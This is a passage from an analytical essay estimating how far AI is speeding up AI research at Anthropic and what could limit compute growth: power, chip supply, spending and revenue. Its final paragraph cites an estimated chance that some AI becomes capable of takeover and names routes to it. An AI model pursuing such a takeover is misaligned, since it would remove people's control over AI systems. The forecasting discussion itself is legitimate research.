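A team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, a figure that includes unreleased models. A single jump in spring 2026, with no change in the rate, could still explain the data from public models alone.

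*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica also reports that the benchmark results put the acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and at only 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

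Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

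Cotra estimated how much faster research must be going. Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress. If training compute supplied between a third and a half of past progress and its growth hasn't changed, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. She allowed for 2 to 3 times, because METR's estimate is uncertain. Improving algorithms takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the gain in labour must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she raised her estimate of the labour gain to roughly 10 times.

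Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models, which agrees with Cotra's estimate, though people have previously overestimated how much AI helps them. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a gain is worth much more than ten times the staff, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

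Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour increased. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

To make software progress 2.5 times as fast by adding labour alone, a company needs 5.3 times as much labour. If research compute grows in proportion to labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. On this basis Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut this, because companies run experiments on a separate part of their chips. But his argument holds only if research compute has grown faster than before, since the old trend already included its usual growth, and Anthropic doesn't publish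 how fast its research compute has grown.

None of these explanations relies on a scale exponent above 1. They differ in how much of the acceleration they attribute to AI's work and how much to extra chips for experiments. Either cause would make a forecast based on the old trend too slow, at least for Anthropic.

### What could slow the growth of computing power

The straight trend lines of the past few years depend on rapidly growing computing power. Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks, including power and data, in its report on AI in 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each one. But growth in sales of new computing capacity has slowed since 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

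Electricity becomes harder to find as AI uses more of it. If computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and chips did 1.4 times as much calculation per watt each year, AI would need about 12 times as much power after four years. Developers have to connect that power at particular sites, and local opposition has already helped to stop some projects.

Past growth may have hidden a limit on chip manufacturing. Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that, when they wrote, AI was using about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI could therefore grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. After 2.7 doublings it would be using all of TSMC's most advanced production, and further growth in the number of chips would have to wait for new factories.

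Money could run out sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about 4 times a year. At that rate, annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion in three years. I don't think any company could sustain that without AI revenue so large that the economy would already count as transformed.

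Revenue has kept up so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. This acceleration comes largely from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so as Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

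If prices fall, revenue could grow more slowly than output. In the example at the start of this section, computing power grows 4-fold a year and output grows 6.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so the company has to spend 2.7 times as much on chips each year. If the price of AI work halves whenever output quadruples, revenue grows only 2.5-fold a year. Investors would have to cover the widening gap between spending and revenue, and growth in computing power would slow once they stopped, even though *a* stayed at 1.3.

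Developers could also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up.

A slowdown in chips might come too late to affect takeoff. Greenblatt and Mallen think that if AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, there is about a 60% chance that some AI will be capable of taking over before AI has raised chip production tenfold above its trend. They say this could happen without a self-sustaining software loop if a developer buys up existing chips, finds an important new algorithm, or gets a single large boost from automating research.
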